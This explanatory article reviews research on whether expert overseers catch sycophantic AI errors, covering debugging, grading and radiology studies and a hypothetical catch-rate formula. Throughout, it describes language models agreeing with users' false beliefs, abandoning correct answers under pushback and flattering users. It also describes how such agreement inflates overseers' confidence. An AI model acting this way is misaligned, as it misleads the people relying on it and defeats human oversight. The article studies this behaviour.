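# How overseer expertise determines whether sycophantic AI errors get caught

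## What does it mean for an overseer to catch a sycophantic error?

Language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes give a wrong answer because it agrees with the user. Researchers call this sycophancy. Whether the error does any harm depends on the overseer, the person who decides whether to accept, correct or reject an AI system's output. A doctor reviewing a suggested diagnosis is an overseer, and so is anyone deciding what to do with a chatbot's reply. Overseers who know the subject would presumably catch more of these errors. How many more matters in practice to hospitals and software teams, and it also matters for scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems that may outperform their supervisors at the task.

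In a debugging experiment reported in *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave students a faulty program that trains a random forest, a model built from many decision trees, to predict which people earn a high income. One of the planted faults was that nothing limited how complex the trees could grow, so the model overfits, meaning it memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Suppose a student believes instead that the model underfits because it is too simple, and asks a chatbot how to fix that. The researchers had set up one of their chatbots to support whatever the student believed. A reply in that style would call the student's insight well-founded and explain how to make the model more complex, which would make the fault worse. The program printed scores for both the training data and the test data, so the evidence against this advice was on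 the screen. The student catches the error if they reject or correct the advice, and misses it if they follow it.

### What makes an error sycophantic

Researchers use "sycophancy" more broadly than this. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours in them into eight kinds. By far the most studied, in 44 of the papers, is output that contradicts a correct answer in favour of the user's mistake. This can happen immediately, when the question contains a false belief, or a few turns later, when the user objects to a correct answer and the AI abandons it. Praise of the user's abilities or work appears in 12 papers. Other forms are less obvious. For example, the chatbot in the debugging case could have listed ways to make the model more complex without saying whether underfitting was the problem.

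Ye and colleagues also asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours, and the one they rated most sycophantic was switching from a right answer to a wrong one after pushback. The researchers disagreed widely about less clear cases. Benchmark results also conflict, with one ranking Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model tested and another ranking it as the least. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found separate signals inside models for three forms of sycophancy: agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims, and praise. They could turn each signal up or down with little effect on the other two. Training a model not to flatter may therefore leave it still agreeing with false claims.

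A sycophantic error, as the term is used here, is a wrong output that the model produced because it agrees with or pleases the person it is addressing. An ordinary error is a wrong output whose content does not depend on what the overseer believes or wants. Some definitions of sycophancy are broader and do not require a mistake. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts any behaviour that affirms the user at the cost of independent judgement or appropriate correction, but does not count warmth, politeness or genuine agreement by themselves. That is a sensible account of what is wrong with sycophancy, but it makes catches hard to count, because scoring an overseer's decision requires knowing whether the output was right.

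A sycophantic error differs from an ordinary one in its cause, which a single transcript may not reveal. In an example from Vennemeyer and colleagues, a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5 asks the model for the answer. If the model answers 5, it may be deferring to the user or it may be bad at arithmetic. Asking the same question neutrally distinguishes the two. If the model answers 6 when the user gives no opinion, but 5 when the user suggests 5, the error is sycophantic. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) make the same distinction mathematically in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They count agreement with a false belief that the prompt conveys, and exclude "competency failures", which arise even when the prompt conveys no belief.

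Pushback tests are a little harder to interpret. The experimenter lets the model answer, objects, and checks whether the answer changes. It might change because the model is sycophantic or because the model was unsure to begin with, so *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) measures conformity against the model's uncertainty. Some researchers, however, attribute every change to sycophancy.

Sycophancy is also separate from confident tone. A model can sound certain when it makes an ordinary error and hesitant when it goes along with a user's false belief. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) raises the concern that fluent, confident wording makes people more likely to follow bad advice, but notes that none of the studies identified in the review tested this directly.

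Of the researchers Ye and colleagues surveyed, 88.7% regard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or similar preference training as the main cause of sycophancy. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the chatbot then learns to produce answers that score well. Shapira and colleagues show that if agreeing with a false belief earns more reward on average than correcting it, even light training of this kind makes false agreement more common. When OpenAI withdrew an overly agreeable update to GPT-4o in April 2025, it blamed a reward signal built on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

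### Automation bias and its two kinds of error

Long before chatbots, aviation researchers used the name "automation bias" for people's tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for themselves. It produces two kinds of mistake: commission errors, where people act on wrong advice, and omission errors, where they miss a problem because the automation did not flag it.

An experiment on prescribing software shows both commission and omission errors. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, had 120 medical students in their last two years of study prescribe for nine invented patients. Each patient's list contained one medicine that was dangerous for that patient. In some scenarios the software gave no alert about the dangerous medicine and a false alarm about a safe one. The students could look up any drug in a standard reference, and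 the researchers had told them to double-check the alerts there. In these scenarios, the students made a commission error 64.3% of the time by obeying the false alarm, and an omission error 77.8% of the time by prescribing the dangerous medicine.

As a baseline for the second figure, students working without alerts still prescribed the dangerous medicine in 49.1% of scenarios. Nearly two-thirds of the misses would probably have happened anyway, so only the excess is evidence of automation bias. Many experiments on wrong AI advice lack an unaided comparison, so a low catch rate in them may mean only that the task was hard.

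Automation bias also doesn't fully fit the debugging case. The medical students relied on an alert instead of checking for themselves, whereas the student with the random forest had already reached a conclusion, which the chatbot then confirmed.

### Counting catches and misses

Errors are counted the same way whatever their cause. In a hypothetical example, an overseer reviews 100 pieces of AI advice, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

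| | Overseer accepts | Overseer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Advice is wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects or corrects, here 8 out of 20, or 40%. The overseer accepted the other 12, so the false approval rate is 60%. Accepting a wrong output is called over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one is called under-reliance. The overseer rejected 8 of the 80 correct outputs, an under-reliance rate of 10%.

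Studies do not always measure accepted errors against the same total. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, ran an experiment in which 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was wrong in 25% of trials. Participants who saw only the model's overall verdict accepted wrong advice in 14.1% of all trials. This was more than half of the trials in which the advice was wrong, so their catch rate was 43.8%.

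Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. If rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right decision, as it does when there are only two options, the overseer in the table makes 80 correct decisions (72 + 8). Someone who accepted everything without reading it would also make 80, with a catch rate of zero. Mishra and colleagues found a similar pattern when they showed some participants the model's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications, as well as its overall verdict. Acceptance of right advice rose from 69.8% to 74.7%, while the catch rate fell from 41.9% to 35.8%. Accuracy still rose by about two percentage points, too little to be confident that the gain was real.

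An overseer who rejects everything catches every error, so a high catch rate means little by itself either, and both rows of the table matter. A catch also doesn't guarantee a correct final answer, because when there are more than two options, the overseer may replace one wrong answer with another.

Newer studies also record the overseer's own first opinion. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, and in 20 of them participants made a decision, saw the AI advice, and could then revise. With this design, researchers can measure how often people who started out wrong switch to right advice, and how often people who started out right reject wrong advice. About half of the experiments used measures of this sort. These measures are an improvement for ordinary errors, but they have a serious gap for sycophantic ones because they leave out every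 case in which the person and the AI system were both wrong from the start, as with the student who believed in underfitting. The plain catch rate in the table includes such cases.

### What studies mean by expertise

"Expert" can refer to at least three qualities, and a person may have one without the others. Domain expertise is knowledge and practised skill in the subject of the output. Seniority is time served or rank. AI literacy is knowledge of how AI systems work and fail, whatever the subject. A consultant with thirty years in post may rarely see the condition in question, and a machine learning engineer may understand language models well but know nothing about drug interactions. The human oversight framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) assigns people with domain knowledge to judge particular outputs and developers to monitor the system's technical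 performance.

Experiments mostly measure expertise with whatever data is easy to collect, and studies of doctors tend to use experience or job title. One mammography experiment that Sánchez describes sorted 27 radiologists into inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced readers, and a trial of GPT-4 recruited both attending physicians and residents, who are still in training. These measures of seniority probably track domain expertise fairly well at the extremes, since a first-year trainee has read few mammograms, but they are poor at distinguishing between two specialists with the same years of experience.

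A test measures knowledge more directly than self-report does. Bo and colleagues gave their participants five multiple-choice questions on machine learning, and scores ranged from one to five, with an average just under three. The test was short, but it shows how much knowledge can vary within a group that a study labels "novices". These students had qualified for the experiment by reporting that they knew the basics and were not experts. Self-reports like this are common and easy to collect, but they are a weak measure here because people who hold a misconception usually don't know that they hold it.

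Researchers usually measure AI literacy by self-rated familiarity or course attendance. Sánchez describes a trial in which all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme. Attendance does not show what they learned, and the trial could not show whether the course helped because it had no untrained group for comparison.

Most research on reliance does not address expertise. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay users or crowd workers.

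### Addressed overseers and third-party reviewers

The student in the debugging case is an addressed overseer, someone who must decide whether the chatbot is right when it is echoing their own belief. A teaching assistant who reads the conversation afterwards is a third-party reviewer, who judges an answer that the chatbot fitted to someone else. Gaube and colleagues make a similar distinction in a radiology example, where one doctor uses an AI tool to read a scan and a senior colleague later audits the decisions. They use "overseer" only for people with an assigned supervisory role, but here the word covers both doctors.

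The wrong answer confirms what the student already believes, while the teaching assistant reads it as a claim about a random forest and has no particular reason to favor it unless they happen to share the student's belief. Research on flattery between people has found a similar difference. People who receive a compliment want to believe it and tend to like whoever gave it, whereas onlookers more often question the motive. However, a reviewer who sees a user and a chatbot agree may mistake this for two independent opinions when there is only one.

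How far any of this applies to AI is mostly unknown. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues found five ways of measuring sycophancy in the literature and criticized the research for not evaluating human perception. Experiments with human participants have begun to appear, but Ye and colleagues say there are still few of them.

Most of the evidence on whether experts catch AI errors concerns ordinary errors, which don't depend on what the overseer believes and are usually planted by experimenters. In the prescribing study, the false alarms were the same whatever the student thought of the medicine. In the used-car study, GPT-5.1 gave its verdict on each car before any participant had seen the listing. An ordinary error can match what an overseer already believes, but only by chance. Bo and colleagues did vary sycophancy deliberately, but all of their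 participants were novices. Few studies vary sycophancy and expertise together, so conclusions about how well experts catch sycophantic errors rest largely on inference from how they handle ordinary ones.

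## Why would knowing the subject help, and when would it fail to?

Applying the evidence on ordinary errors to sycophantic ones requires some idea of why expertise helps. To catch an AI system's wrong answer, an overseer normally has to check it by working out or recalling what they think the answer should be. Their own judgement then has to differ from the wrong answer. Finally, they have to reject or correct the output rather than decide that the AI system probably knows better.

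### Three steps to a catch

Let k be the probability that the overseer checks a wrong output. Let s be the chance that an overseer who checks it shares the error, so that they disagree with the output with probability 1 − s. Let r be the probability that an overseer who disagrees acts on it. Then:

Catch rate = k(1 − s)r

The formula is an illustration, not a published or fitted model, and the numbers below are hypothetical. A novice checks half of the wrong outputs (k = 0.5), shares the error in 40% of those (s = 0.4), and acts on half of the disagreements (r = 0.5). This novice catches 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 15%, of ordinary errors. An expert with k = 0.8, s = 0.1 and r = 0.8 catches 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 58%.

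Knowing the subject affects s most directly, but lowering s alone helps little. A novice who acquired the expert's knowledge but kept their own habits would have a catch rate of only 22.5%. Most of the expert's advantage in this example comes from checking more often and deferring less. That advantage would vanish if the expert checked only one wrong output in five, because the expert's catch rate would fall to about 14%, slightly below the novice's.

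The value of s also depends on the kind of question. If a question has only two possible answers, an overseer who gets it wrong will have chosen the same wrong answer as the AI system. With many possible answers, two unrelated mistakes rarely coincide, so an overseer can be wrong quite often and still notice that the AI system's answer is different. Shared misconceptions raise s again, because a model that learned from what people wrote may well repeat their common mistakes.

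The formula leaves out errors that an overseer catches by rejecting answers without checking them.

### When the AI system repeats the overseer's own mistake

For a purely sycophantic error, s is 1. The output is wrong because the overseer is wrong in the same way, so an overseer who checks it against their own belief finds nothing to disagree with. The catch rate is zero for both the novice and the expert, even though the expert is more diligent and more willing to overrule the AI system.

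Expertise still helps before any checking begins, because an expert has fewer false beliefs for the model to endorse. Suppose a model answers correctly unless the user holds a false belief, in which case it agrees with the user. Over 100 questions, a novice with wrong beliefs on 40 receives 40 sycophantic errors, an expert with wrong beliefs on 10 receives 10, and neither catches any. An experiment that measured only catch rates would show no benefit from expertise, even though the expert ends up with a quarter as many wrong answers. By comparison, if a model made ordinary errors on 20 of the 100 questions regardless of who asked, the novice would accept 17 of them and the expert eight or nine.

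Setting s to exactly 1 is an extreme assumption. People hold some beliefs only tentatively, and someone who reworks a problem from the beginning may find their own mistake even after a chatbot has endorsed it. Experts are probably better at finding such mistakes, but they need a reason to rework the problem, and disagreement from the chatbot would normally have given them one.

A more dependable remedy is evidence that doesn't come from the overseer's own belief. In the debugging experiment, a student who is convinced that the model underfits can still compare the training and test scores and see that the model does much better on the examples it was trained on. Suppose a test like this exposes 70% of sycophantic errors to anyone who uses it, so that s falls from 1 to 0.3. The novice's catch rate rises from zero to 17.5% and the expert's to about 45%. Using the same s for both favors the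 novice, because a student has to learn that a gap between the two scores indicates overfitting.

A third-party reviewer lowers s differently, because they may not hold the user's belief. If the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the user's, they catch sycophantic errors at the same rates as ordinary ones.

| Type of error and check | Novice catches | Expert catches |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error, own judgement | 15% | 58% |
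| Sycophantic error, own judgement | 0% | 0% |
| Sycophantic error, outside test | 17.5% | 45% |
| Sycophantic error, third-party reviewer | 15% | 58% |

The bottom row overstates the catch rate for experts who review other experts. Questions that one specialist gets wrong tend to be hard, and a colleague with the same training may have learned the same mistake. If the reviewer shares 40% of the first expert's errors instead of 10%, the catch rate drops from 58% to 38%. A reviewer from a neighbouring field who knows enough to judge the answer might then do better than a closer colleague.

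### What experiments on advice show about knowledge

In judge-advisor experiments, psychologists study how people respond to a view that differs from their own. A participant, the judge, answers a question, sees someone else's answer, and then gives a final answer. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 undergraduates for the dates of 15 historical events and showed them estimates from other students. The participants earned a bonus for accurate final answers, so they had a reason to use the advice well.

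The usual measure in these experiments is the weight of advice, (f − i)/(a − i), where i is the judge's initial answer, a is the advice and f is the final answer. A weight of 0 means that the judge ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that the judge adopted it completely. In Yaniv's sample question, a judge dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905 and the adviser suggests 1830. If the judge settled on 1890, the weight would be 15/75, or 0.2. (The canal opened in 1869.)

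Judges usually trust themselves more than the adviser, a tendency that researchers call egocentric discounting. The students gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, although the advisers were about as accurate as they were. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) attributes this tendency to people knowing why they hold their own opinion but not why the adviser holds a different one. Bonaccio and Dalal (2006) reviewed the early research, and *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 later studies. It reports that in estimation tasks people move about a third of the way towards the advice on average.

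When Yaniv split the students by the accuracy of their first answers, the more knowledgeable half gave the advice a weight of 0.20, against 0.33 for the rest. In the Suez example, this is the difference between ending up at 1890 and at about 1880. Yaniv suggests that people weigh an opinion by the evidence they can recall for it, and those who know more can recall more evidence for their own view. In terms of the three steps, knowledge seems to raise r as well as lower s.

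The gap between more and less knowledgeable judges was wider when the advice was further from their own answers. In a second experiment, with 48 participants, a computer picked advice that was near to, moderately far from or very far from each person's first estimate. The more knowledgeable half gave very distant advice a weight of 0.17, while the others gave it 0.49. For nearby advice the weights were 0.33 and 0.44, a difference that could be due to chance. This suggests that knowledge would help less in catching sycophantic errors, which are as near to the overseer's own answer as advice can get.

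#### Recognising a wrong answer

Experts can also recognise familiar patterns. Someone who has trained many random forests may see a near-perfect training score next to a mediocre test score and suspect overfitting without having to reason it through. This would make checking quicker and more accurate, raising k and lowering s. But it could fail when a wrong answer closely resembles the right answer to a more common problem.

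Yaniv's third experiment showed that people could tell good advice from bad to some extent, though it did not test recognition directly. A computer generated advice for 76 participants by adding years to their first estimates or subtracting years from them, so that half of the advice pointed towards the truth and half away from it. Nobody told the participants which was which, yet on average they gave more weight to the helpful advice. Yaniv suggests that they could recall more support for it.

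When the advice was very distant, the more knowledgeable half gave a weight of 0.27 to helpful advice and 0.18 to misleading advice. The less knowledgeable half gave 0.29 and 0.34. The two groups gave similar weight to helpful advice, but the less knowledgeable half gave nearly twice as much weight to misleading advice. This is roughly how a higher catch rate among the more knowledgeable would appear in this kind of task. However, the less knowledgeable half's pattern was erratic across distances, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

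There are bigger reasons to be cautious about applying these results to AI oversight. The "more knowledgeable" participants were people who scored above the median at dating historical events, not historians. Overseers also often have to accept or reject an answer, which is closer to making a choice than an estimate. Kämmer and colleagues report weaker evidence of egocentric discounting in choices, where participants frequently adopted the advice. If overseers do the same, r may be lower in practice than the estimation experiments suggest, for both novices and experts.

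### Confidence in the first answer

Whether people act on a disagreement depends heavily on how confident they were beforehand. Kämmer and colleagues call confidence in one's own judgement "perhaps the most important" of the cognitive factors that determine how much people use advice, with more confident people using less. Confidence often reflects knowledge, which is one reason to expect a higher r from experts, but it has other sources. In the experiments Kämmer and colleagues review, people who felt more powerful or who decided as part of a group were also more confident and took less advice. A senior doctor or manager might therefore overrule an AI system more readily than a junior colleague would, even if they know no more about the case.

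Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, split the use of advice into two stages: deciding whether to change an answer, then deciding how far to change it. They recruited more than 1,100 crowdworkers for tasks such as identifying the period of a painting or spotting sarcasm in online comments, and 37 dermatologists to decide from photographs whether to biopsy skin lesions. Everyone answered on a sliding scale, saw advice, and answered again. Participants who were confident in their first answer were less likely to change it, and this held for the dermatologists too.

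Dermatologists with more years of practice also changed their answers less often. Among those who did change, experience had no clear effect on the size of the change. This fits the idea that experience raises r, but the measure was years in practice, not skill at diagnosing lesions. Keeping their first answers was also not obviously wise, because the advice was right 83.3% of the time and those first answers only about 68% of the time.

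People's beliefs about AI, as well as their confidence, affected how they responded to advice. In the crowdworker experiments, Vodrahalli and colleagues gave everyone the same advice but told some people it came from other humans and others that it came from an AI system. Most participants thought people would be better than AI at detecting sarcasm, and on that task they changed their answers 39.8% of the time after "human" advice and 34.0% after "AI" advice. On the other three tasks, where most expected AI to do better, the "AI" advice had more effect. An expert who believes that AI systems now outperform specialists could therefore notice a wrong answer and still defer to it.

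### What agreement does to confidence

The weight of advice can't measure the effect of a sycophantic answer. If the advice is identical to the judge's first answer, the denominator, a − i, is zero and the weight is undefined. If the two are close, the judge has little room to move toward the advice. A researcher who looked only at final answers could conclude that sycophantic advice has no influence.

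Advice that agrees with a person's initial opinion can still affect their confidence. In *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, Soll, Palley and Rader (2022) measured changes in people's best guesses and in the probabilities they assigned to different answers. When a high-quality adviser largely agreed with someone's initial opinion, the person's best guess and its accuracy barely changed, but their confidence rose significantly. Since people are typically overconfident already, this can leave them worse calibrated than before the advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues similarly found that advice on the same side as a person's first answer made them more certain.

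An overseer can reasonably become more confident when an adviser independently reaches the same answer. A sycophantic model's agreement is not independent, but the overseer may have no way of knowing that. In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2009), participants made more accurate judgements after seeing independently drawn opinions, which often conflicted, but felt more confident after seeing opinions that agreed because the researchers had not sampled them independently. In a betting task from the same research, participants bet on their answers 58% of the time after seeing the dependent opinions and 42% after seeing the independent ones, according to an extract in the blog post *Echo Chamber Confidence*.

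These experiments used human opinions, not a chatbot that adjusts its answers to the user. If the effect carries over to such chatbots, a sycophantic error that gets past one check can also weaken later ones, because an overseer who has become surer of a false belief has less reason to run an outside test and may be harder for a third-party reviewer to persuade. Experts have no obvious protection against this. They may hold fewer false beliefs, but an agreeable model can reinforce the ones they do hold, just as it can a novice's.

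### Why experienced people may check less

The expert in the example has so far checked more often than the novice, but experience could easily have the opposite effect. Someone who has approved thousands of similar outputs may stop working out an answer for each one, and so miss errors they have the knowledge to catch. People who monitor reliable automation similarly tend to pay less attention to it.

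Overseers can also come to trust a tool more than they should. Suppose a system makes ordinary errors in 5% of its outputs, and overseers learn about errors only by catching them. The expert in the example, who catches 58% of errors, notices one in about every 35 outputs, while the novice notices one in about every 133. The system is 95% reliable, but it appears about 97% reliable to the expert and more than 99% reliable to the novice. Even the expert might see dozens of outputs in a row without finding anything wrong.

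Noticing a single mistake can do a lot to correct this. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that advisers' reputations form quickly and that a good one may be easier to lose than to gain. But an error can damage a reputation only if someone notices it. If every error were sycophantic and nobody ran an outside test, the system would look perfect to both overseers. Its agreement may even increase their trust in it, because people who receive no feedback may judge an adviser against answers they already feel sure of. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) tested this hypothesis.

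Once people trust an adviser, they tend to follow the advice without examining it closely, as *Trust is a two-way street* (2025) notes. They may also stop forming their own opinion before looking at the advice. In several experiments that Kämmer and colleagues review, participants who had not first made their own estimate ended up closer to the adviser's estimate than those who had. An experienced overseer who used to solve each case before comparing answers, but now reads the AI system's answer first, has probably lost some of the benefit of knowing the subject.

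None of this shows that k falls with experience, or by how much. Experienced people also know where errors usually occur, and if they focus their checks there, they might catch more errors while checking less. In the formula, k is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer checks, not the share of all outputs. An expert who checks only a fifth of a system's answers could still have a k of 0.8 if that fifth contains 80% of the wrong answers.

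### Experts who regraded instead of overseeing

A small set of workshops shows how hard it can be to direct attention in this way. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) recruited 12 people with grading experience in psychology or computer science. The psychologists were doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, and the computer scientists were bachelor's and master's students. OpenAI's o4-mini had awarded points to 41 answers for each of two exercises. Participants had a sample solution and 20 minutes to check whether it had graded correctly.

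Most of them began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their points with the AI system's. This was hardly feasible, since they had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Participants in all four groups later judged the approach inefficient, and one complained that "you still had to read everything". Another knew that the task was to oversee the AI system but "reverted to old habits of grading exams", and blamed the answers' layout.

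Regrading helps because it forces the overseer to reach their own judgement, but it covers few answers. If careful grading takes 30 seconds per answer, an overseer gets through 40 of the 82 before time runs out. If errors are spread evenly, k is then about 0.5, however well the overseer knows the subject. Faas and colleagues didn't measure how many grading errors the participants found, so the workshops show how these experts approached the task but not how well they did it.

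After reflecting on their first attempt, the participants proposed checking only some of the answers, but they disagreed about which ones. Some wanted to look at answers with zero or full marks, or at unusual answers, where they expected the AI system to do worse. One wanted to find students whom the system had failed unfairly, and argued that "too many points do not hurt the student". Others considered picking the answers that were easiest or most fun to check. Each choice affects which errors an overseer can catch. Someone who looks only for unfair fails will miss points the system awarded by mistake, even if they would have recognised the mistake immediately.

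The participants were experts in the subject and in grading, but they knew little about the AI system. They asked for confidence scores, explanations and information about its strengths and weaknesses, and one psychologist thought more information about the system would have made the shift from grading to overseeing easier. This suggests that AI literacy could raise k by helping experts know where to look. That literacy would be less useful against sycophantic errors if the overseer relied on the system's own confidence score, since a model can express high confidence when it is only agreeing with the user.

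Some groups tried to solve the problem through interface design. Two left out the accept-or-reject decision for individual answers, and one of these also separated finding errors from fixing them, so that users would not slip back into grading. These changes might free an expert to look for patterns across many answers, but they might also discourage the expert from judging what each answer deserves. Without that judgement, the expert has nothing to compare with the AI system's grade.

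## Do experienced clinicians reject wrong AI readings of medical images more often?

The grading workshops did not count the errors participants caught. In radiology, researchers can count them by comparing a clinician's decision with a biopsy result or with what happened to the patient over the following years. Experienced clinicians usually reject more wrong AI readings than beginners do, but they still accept many. When an AI tool misses a disease rather than raising a false alarm, even clinicians with many years of practice can do much worse than they would alone.

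Radiologists call these experiments reader studies. In a complete design, each clinician reads the same scans with and without AI, several weeks apart so that they forget the details. The AI advice is right on some scans and wrong on others. The difference between a clinician's two readings of a scan shows the effect of the advice. But many studies leave out the unaided reading.

The usual scores are sensitivity, the share of diseased patients the reader flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients the reader clears. Missing disease because the AI missed it (an omission error) lowers sensitivity, and accepting the AI's false alarm (a commission error) lowers specificity.

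### Wrong ratings on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave them reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

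Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly, moderately experienced ones 81.3% and very experienced ones 82.3%. On the 12 mammograms with a wrong suggestion, inexperienced radiologists were correct 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%. Radiologists may have rejected wrong suggestions slightly more often than this, since someone can reject a wrong rating and still choose another wrong one.

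Sánchez considers this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias and says it has strong internal validity because the same radiologists received both right and wrong suggestions. However, these accompanied different mammograms. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were also harder to read, some of the fall from 82.3% to 45.5% would have happened without any advice, and the study had no unaided readings to check this against. The comparison between groups is safer because everyone rated the same 12 images. Experienced radiologists made fewer mistakes on them, though they might have done so without the suggestions too.

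Dratsch and colleagues also scored how strongly the radiologists followed wrong suggestions. On mammograms where the suggested rating was too high, the score averaged 4.0 for inexperienced radiologists, 2.4 for moderately experienced ones and 1.2 for very experienced ones. More experienced radiologists clearly did better, but this result is for suggestions that made a mammogram look more worrying than it was.

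AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study led by the Milan radiologist Filippo Pesapane. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with an AI system's ratings, and finally with heatmaps showing which areas had influenced the system. The researchers had moved 30% of the ratings by one category, making them wrong but still plausible. When radiologists saw the wrong rating before making a decision, the least experienced pair followed it 41.7% of the time and the most experienced pair 30.0%. These percentages represent 25 and 18 readings out of 60, and with only two people in each group, one unusually trusting radiologist could account for the gap.

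On the other half of the altered cases, the radiologists gave their own reading before they saw the AI rating. The least experienced pair then abandoned a correct reading for the wrong AI rating in 38.3% of cases, and the most experienced pair did so in 28.3%. Of the three steps to a catch, they failed at r, the willingness to act on a disagreement, since they had already read the image correctly.

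Heatmaps roughly halved the rate at which the radiologists followed wrong ratings, to 20.0% for the least experienced pair and about 17% for the most experienced, nearly closing the gap between them. But the radiologists did the heatmap readings last, so practice with the tool may explain part of the improvement.

### False alarms on brain scans and X-rays

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) shows more clearly how people respond to false alarms. Nine radiologists read 20 scans with and without a commercial tool that marks possible brain aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall that can burst. The two readings were at least four weeks apart. Half of the scans contained at least one false alarm, so the researchers could compare each radiologist's verdicts on the same stretch of artery with and without the tool.

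The table shows how often the radiologists were certain there was no aneurysm at the site of a false alarm, and how often they recommended a follow-up MRI scan for it. Each group made 30 ratings with the tool and 30 without it.

| Readers | Certain of no aneurysm, without AI | Certain of no aneurysm, with false alarm | Follow-up MRI, without AI | Follow-up MRI, with false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
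| Inexperienced | 19 | 7 | 9 | 21 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Very experienced | 19 | 19 | 8 | 6 |

Without AI, the three groups were almost equally good at recognising these harmless vessels, and their responses differed only when the tool's reading contradicted theirs. Experience therefore seems to have helped by making radiologists more likely to keep to their own verdict (a higher r), with little effect on their chance of sharing the tool's mistake (s). The inexperienced radiologists had some reason to defer, because they found only 69% of the real aneurysms without the tool and all of them with it.

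Each group had only three radiologists, so the result could reflect a few individuals. The way the researchers determined which alarms were false may also have favored the most experienced group. Two senior neuroradiologists decided by consensus, and the definitive imaging test was available for only one patient. Very experienced readers are likely to agree with each other even when they are wrong, a problem that a biopsy result does not have.

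Some of the radiologists' comments also show that they can accept an alarm without believing it, so an expert under pressure could recognize a false alarm and still order the extra scan. Two told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. Another said that referring doctors become uneasy when they hear about an AI finding, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with it.

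Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, asked 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers to look for abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands. Radiographers take X-rays and, in some hospitals, also report on them. The participants gave an answer, saw a heatmap, and then saw the AI system's yes-or-no diagnosis with a percentage for its confidence. The system was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations, and it was 99.3% confident in one of its wrong answers.

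On the examinations the AI system got wrong, the students' accuracy fell 9.6 percentage points after they saw its advice, from 59.0% to 49.4%. The radiographers' accuracy fell 4.3 points, from 68.6% to 64.3%. Because there were only two possible answers, accuracy after the advice is also the share of wrong AI readings that each group rejected. The radiographers finished about 15 points ahead, but they were already almost 10 points ahead before they saw any advice. Most of their advantage came from reading X-rays better, and a smaller part came from being swayed less by the AI system.

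Even that smaller part is uncertain, because the radiographers' final figure is based on 39 decisions and the difference in accuracy between the groups was not statistically significant. The evidence that radiographers changed their minds less often is stronger. After seeing the diagnosis, students reported changing their answer 32.7% of the time and radiographers 19.3%, a statistically significant difference. Conditions were also very different from a hospital's, since many participants looked at the X-rays on their phones.

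### Radiologists compared with other physicians

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) used a short task, which made a larger sample possible. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each physician diagnosed eight cases using written advice, which was wrong for two of them. The researchers chose those two cases at random, so case difficulty cannot explain the results, though it might in the mammography experiment.

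Among the radiologists, 28.3% reached the right diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, and 27.5% got both wrong. Among the other physicians, 17.3% got both right and 41.7% got both wrong. If the rest got one of the two right, radiologists were correct on about 50% of cases with wrong advice and other physicians on about 38%. The radiologists' advantage is smaller than the one among the mammogram readers, but it comes from a sample nearly ten times as large.

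However, radiologists were no less affected by the advice. They performed 40.1% better when the advice was right than when it was wrong, compared with 37.5% for the other physicians. As with the radiographers, expertise seems to have raised overall accuracy without making people much more resistant to wrong advice. The study did not test physicians without advice, so it cannot show how many of the wrong diagnoses the advice caused.

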